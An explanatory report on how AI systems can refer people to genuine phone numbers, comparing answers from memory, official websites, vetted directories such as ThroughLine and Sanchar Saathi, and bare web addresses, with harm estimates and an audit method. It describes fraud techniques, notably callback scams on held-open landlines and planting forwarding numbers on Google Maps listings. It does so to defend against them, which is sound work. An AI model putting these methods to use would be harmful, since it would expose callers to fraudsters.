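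Fraudsters also exploit the advice to hang up and dial 159. Ivybridge Today's *Sophisticated phone scam warning* describes a police alert about callers who pose as a bank and tell the victim to do this. On some landlines the fraudster can hold the line open, so the victim hears what sounds like a dial tone, dials and reaches the same gang. The police suggest using another phone or waiting 30 to 60 seconds, while Which?'s *Phone scams* recommends waiting at least 10 to 15 minutes. Using another phone is better because the victim doesn't have to know which wait is long enough.

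### Number ranges that only some organisations can use

The British numbering plan also reserves numbers beginning 030 for public sector and not-for-profit bodies. This could help with referrals to charities and public services, because the prefix is some evidence of what kind of body holds the number. It is weaker evidence than a .gov address, since a sham non-profit might obtain an 030 number. An AI system could also question an 030 number that a page lists for an airline.

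Ofcom also reserves several six-digit numbers that start with 116, including 116 123 for emotional support helplines and 116 111 for children's helplines. Both are free to call, and the operators may not sell or advertise anything during a call. Only organisations named in Ofcom's numbering records may use these numbers, so a fraudster posing as one of the helplines would have to persuade people to dial a different number.

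A fixed number can also outlast an organisation's name. Britain's national fraud reporting service changed its name from Action Fraud to Report Fraud but kept its phone number for England, Wales and Northern Ireland. An AI system that gives the old name with that number can still direct a victim to the right place.

### India's list of bank contacts

Fixed numbers can cover only a few services, because people have to remember them. India has instead tried to list its financial companies' contact details in one searchable government directory. In *Prevention of financial frauds perpetrated using voice calls and SMS* (2025), the Reserve Bank of India told banks, lenders and payment companies to supply verified customer care numbers by 31 March 2025. The Department of Telecommunications would then publish them on Sanchar Saathi, its website for protecting phone users.

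*Unsure if a call Is from your bank?* (Gupta, 2025) says users can search the listing by a bank's name, website, email address or phone number. Searching by number is the most useful option for someone who already has a number from an AI system, because she can check whether it belongs to her bank. Sanchar Saathi says people can also check numbers that call them, but a faked caller ID showing the bank's number would also match.

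In November 2025, more than seven months after the deadline, the listing still had serious gaps. Gupta found that the entry for ICICI Bank, one of India's largest banks, lacked important contact details, and that searches for the Reserve Bank and the securities regulator found nothing. A number that isn't in the listing may therefore be genuine, though its absence is a good reason to check further. If the listing held 80% of genuine numbers and no false ones, a failed search would cut the odds that a number was genuine to a fifth of what they had been.

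The Department of Telecommunications (2026) nevertheless tells people, in an advisory dated 29 April, to use the listing to verify their bank's details. No AI company appears to have announced that its assistant checks bank details against it.

Software could more easily use a list that the regulator designed for it. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority, which supervises the city's banks, offers its *List of Hotlines for Reporting Loss of Credit Cards* through an API, an interface that lets one program request data from another. It also offers API access to banks' contact details and to hotlines for checking whether a caller works for a bank. An assistant connected to these lists could look up a bank's entry without running a web search.

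The Reserve Bank of India also publishes a list with no phone numbers, only links to the page where each bank explains how to complain. This leaves each bank to keep its own numbers up to date, but the links can break. The Reserve Bank later told banks to move to web addresses ending in .bank.in, a restricted ending, by 31 October 2025. A list from before that date would depend on the banks' old addresses still working.

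### ThroughLine's directory of helplines

The vetted directory that AI companies use most visibly lists crisis helplines. The startup ThroughLine maintains it and runs a public version called Find A Helpline. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have hired ThroughLine to redirect users to crisis support, according to Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026). OpenAI's help page sends people outside the United States to Find A Helpline, and Anthropic's *Crisis helpline support in Claude* includes answers that the company prepared with ThroughLine.

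ThroughLine scores each service on nine points to decide whether it is a legitimate, active helpline, and a service must get through at least the seventh stage. A listed service must be free, offer help without an appointment, and have a person answering rather than a chatbot. ThroughLine gets the details from the helpline itself, tests selected phone numbers and web addresses, and corrects entries daily when helplines report changes.

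| | 159 | Sanchar Saathi | ThroughLine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who vouches for the details | Member banks and phone companies | The banks themselves | The helplines, after ThroughLine's scoring |
| How often someone rechecks them | Not published | Not published | "Regularly" |
| AI companies known to use it | None | None | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google |

"Regularly" could mean every week or every two years. ThroughLine also doesn't publish how many numbers it tests or how many fail. ThroughLine's *Connect your global community to real-time crisis support in 100+ countries* claims that half the information on some commonly used helpline websites is out of date. That may be true, but ThroughLine sells an alternative to those websites, and a comparable figure for its own directory would be more useful. Its web pages variously give its coverage as over 100, over 130 or over 170 countries, probably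 because the pages with the lower figures are old.

Some countries also have no helpline for the directory to list. ThroughLine says that only a quarter of countries with fewer than a million people have one. An assistant that must name a helpline may give a number from memory, or one from a neighbouring country that the caller can't reach.

To make a good referral, an assistant with access to a good directory still has to recognise the need, work out where the person is and show the right entry. Robert Hart, a London-based reporter at The Verge, tested the reliability of several chatbots' safety features by telling the chatbots that he was struggling and considering self-harm. He called the results disappointing.

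### False listings on Google Maps

A directory is also an attractive target, because one false entry can mislead everyone who trusts it. In early 2014 Bryan Seely, a network engineer from the Seattle area, put phone numbers he controlled on Google Maps listings for the FBI's San Francisco office and the Secret Service in Washington. His system recorded each call and forwarded it to the real agency, so callers had no reason to suspect anything. Seely then told the Secret Service what he had done.

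Google's methods for verifying businesses included posting a code to the listed address or phoning the listed number with one. These checks show that whoever made the listing controls the address or number, but not that they represent the organisation it names. A fraudster who lists his own number can therefore easily pass the phone check.

*Pinning Down Abuse on Google Maps* (2017), by Danny Yuxing Huang and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, and Google, examined more than 100,000 listings that Google had suspended for abuse. About 40% advertised tradespeople who come to the customer, such as locksmiths and plumbers. In about one in eight, someone had claimed the listing of a real business, often a hotel or restaurant, to collect a fee for sending it customers. To pass Google's checks, the abusers rented mailboxes and bought cheap internet phone numbers.

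Google said that fewer than 0.5% of local searches led to a fake listing. That figure excludes fakes that Google had not detected. It is also an average across all searches, and fraudsters prefer some categories, so someone who urgently needed a locksmith was probably much more likely to see a fake than someone looking for a museum.

Google has since made false listings harder to create. It limited how many businesses could register at one address, and by its own count the number of fakes fell 70% from a peak in June 2015. In 2017 it closed Map Maker, which let the public edit its maps, and it now often asks owners for a video of their premises. Google said it still removed or blocked more than 12 million fake business profiles in 2023. In a 2024 test, Mike Blumenthal was still able to get a false phone number accepted. He controlled the listing, which made his test easier than Seely's, but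 a fraudster who took over an owner's account would have the same advantage.

The public can't edit 159 or ThroughLine's directory in this way, which makes both safer. But they cover far fewer organisations, since 159 has 27 brands and ThroughLine has about 1,500 services, while Google Maps has many millions of businesses. A closed directory can also accept a false update if an intruder takes over a charity's email account and reports a "new" number. Staff can guard against this by ringing the old number before they change the entry or, if that number is dead, by checking with the charity through the contact details in a charity register.

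### Four ways to answer

An AI system can refer someone to an established organisation by giving a number from the model's memory, one read from the official domain at that moment, one from a directory, or only the official web address.

| What the answer contains | How it most often fails | Where it works best |
|---|---|---|
| A number from memory | The model invents it or repeats an old one | National short numbers such as 999 and 159 |
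| A number read live from the official domain | The page hides the number or lists several | Companies with a clear contact page |
| A directory entry | The entry is missing or out of date | Helplines, banks and charities |
| The official web address alone | The person can't find a number there and gives up | Companies that offer no phone support |

Relying on an AI system's memory is risky for nearly all numbers except a few famous ones. Reading the number live from the official domain gives the most up-to-date result, but search results are a poor guide to which domain is official. The system can get the domain from a directory or register and then read the number on that domain, which is better than either step alone. A mismatch with the directory's number would also show its staff that the entry may be out of date.

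If the directory and the organisation's website agree, the directory may have copied the website, but that is less worrying here because the details came from the organisation's own page.

Giving only the organisation's official web address is the most cautious way to refer someone. There are no digits for the model to get wrong, and the answer stays correct if the organisation changes its phone number. But the user still has to do the hardest part, which is finding the number, and Alex Rivlin and Marcia Hannon both turned to Google after an official channel had failed them.

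### When leaving out the number does more harm

Suppose an AI system makes 100,000 referrals with a phone number and 5% of the numbers are wrong. If a tenth of the wrong ones reach a fraudster, then

100,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 500

people are exposed to one. Not all of them would lose money. In the Norwegian case, about 18% of calls to the false airline lines lasted more than ten minutes, and at that rate about 90 of the 500 would have a long conversation with a fraudster.

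The other 4,500 wrong numbers reach a stranger, an unrelated business or nobody. To compare this with the alternatives, assume also that:

- a fifth of the people who get one of these harmless wrong numbers give up looking for help;
- a checked directory has wrong numbers 1% of the time, and a tenth of those also reach a fraudster;
- the official web address is always right, but 2% of the people who receive only an address give up;
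- another 10% of them go back to a search engine, where 1% find a fraudster's number.

| Answer given to 100,000 people | Exposed to a fraudster | Give up |
|---|---|---|
| An unchecked number, 5% wrong | 500 | 900 |
| A checked number, 1% wrong | 100 | 180 |
| The official web address alone | 100 | 2,000 |

Giving only the web address instead of the unchecked number spares 400 people from a fraudster but makes 1,100 more people give up. It is the better answer only if meeting a fraudster is at least 2.75 times as bad as going without help. That is easy to believe for an airline refund, because a person who gives up today can usually try again tomorrow. It is very hard to believe for a suicide helpline, and an assistant that withheld the helpline's number to avoid fraud would probably do more harm than good.

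A checked number does at least as well as an unchecked number or a bare address on both counts, so an assistant only has to choose between the last two when no good directory has an entry. It could then give the official address and the exact page where the number appears, which should reduce the share of people who give up.

Nobody has published the real values of these rates, and the result is sensitive to them. The assumed tenth of wrong numbers that belong to fraudsters is an average over invented numbers, which hardly ever do, and planted ones, which almost always do. If half the wrong numbers were planted, the exposed group would be around 2,500 instead of 500, and leaving out the number would look much better.

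### Auditing a directory by test calls

A directory's error rate is fairly easy to measure. An auditor draws entries at random, dials each number during its stated opening hours and records who answers. The sample has to be random because the directory's staff would naturally pick well-known entries, which are the least likely to be wrong.

As with repeated queries to a chatbot, the chance that n tests in a row find nothing wrong is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the share of wrong entries. The auditor looks for the value of p at which a clean sample would happen only 5% of the time:

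(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

After 300 calls without an error, she can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of error-free calls gives a quick estimate of this limit.

| Calls | Wrong entries found | Error rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
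| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

The formula assumes that the directory is much larger than the sample. For a directory of 1,500 numbers, about the size of ThroughLine's, 300 clean calls would cover a fifth of the entries. The auditor could then rule out more than 13 wrong numbers, or 0.9% of the directory, which is slightly lower than the formula's limit.

Ringing a number and asking "Is this Quellmoor Tenants' Aid?" is a poor test, because a fraudster will say yes. Even checking that the person who answered worked for the organisation would not have exposed Seely's listings, since callers reached real FBI or Secret Service staff. A call can show that the line works, but to confirm whose line it is, the auditor also has to compare the number with the organisation's own records. She can read them on its official domain, or write to its registered address and ask for a list of its numbers.

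Test calls to crisis lines need extra care, because a call can occupy a counsellor while someone in danger waits. The auditor should arrange the calls with the helpline in advance, keep them to a few seconds and avoid busy hours. The risk of occupying counsellors may be one reason ThroughLine tests only selected numbers, though it doesn't give a reason.

An audit result applies only to the day of the test. If 10% of helplines changed their numbers each year and nobody updated the directory, a list that was fully correct in January would be about 5% wrong by July, which is the rate assumed for unchecked numbers in the calculation above. A directory that publishes its error rate should also publish the audit date and how quickly its entries change.

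A random sample also gives every entry the same chance of being checked, although some receive thousands of times as many referrals as others. An auditor could test the 50 most-used numbers every week and sample the rest a few times a year. Even then, sampling would be unlikely to catch an attack on one entry. If a fraudster corrupts a single number in a directory of 100,000, a sample of 300 has a 0.3% chance of including it. The better defence is to examine every change to a phone number before it goes live, because the fraudster's change would be among them.
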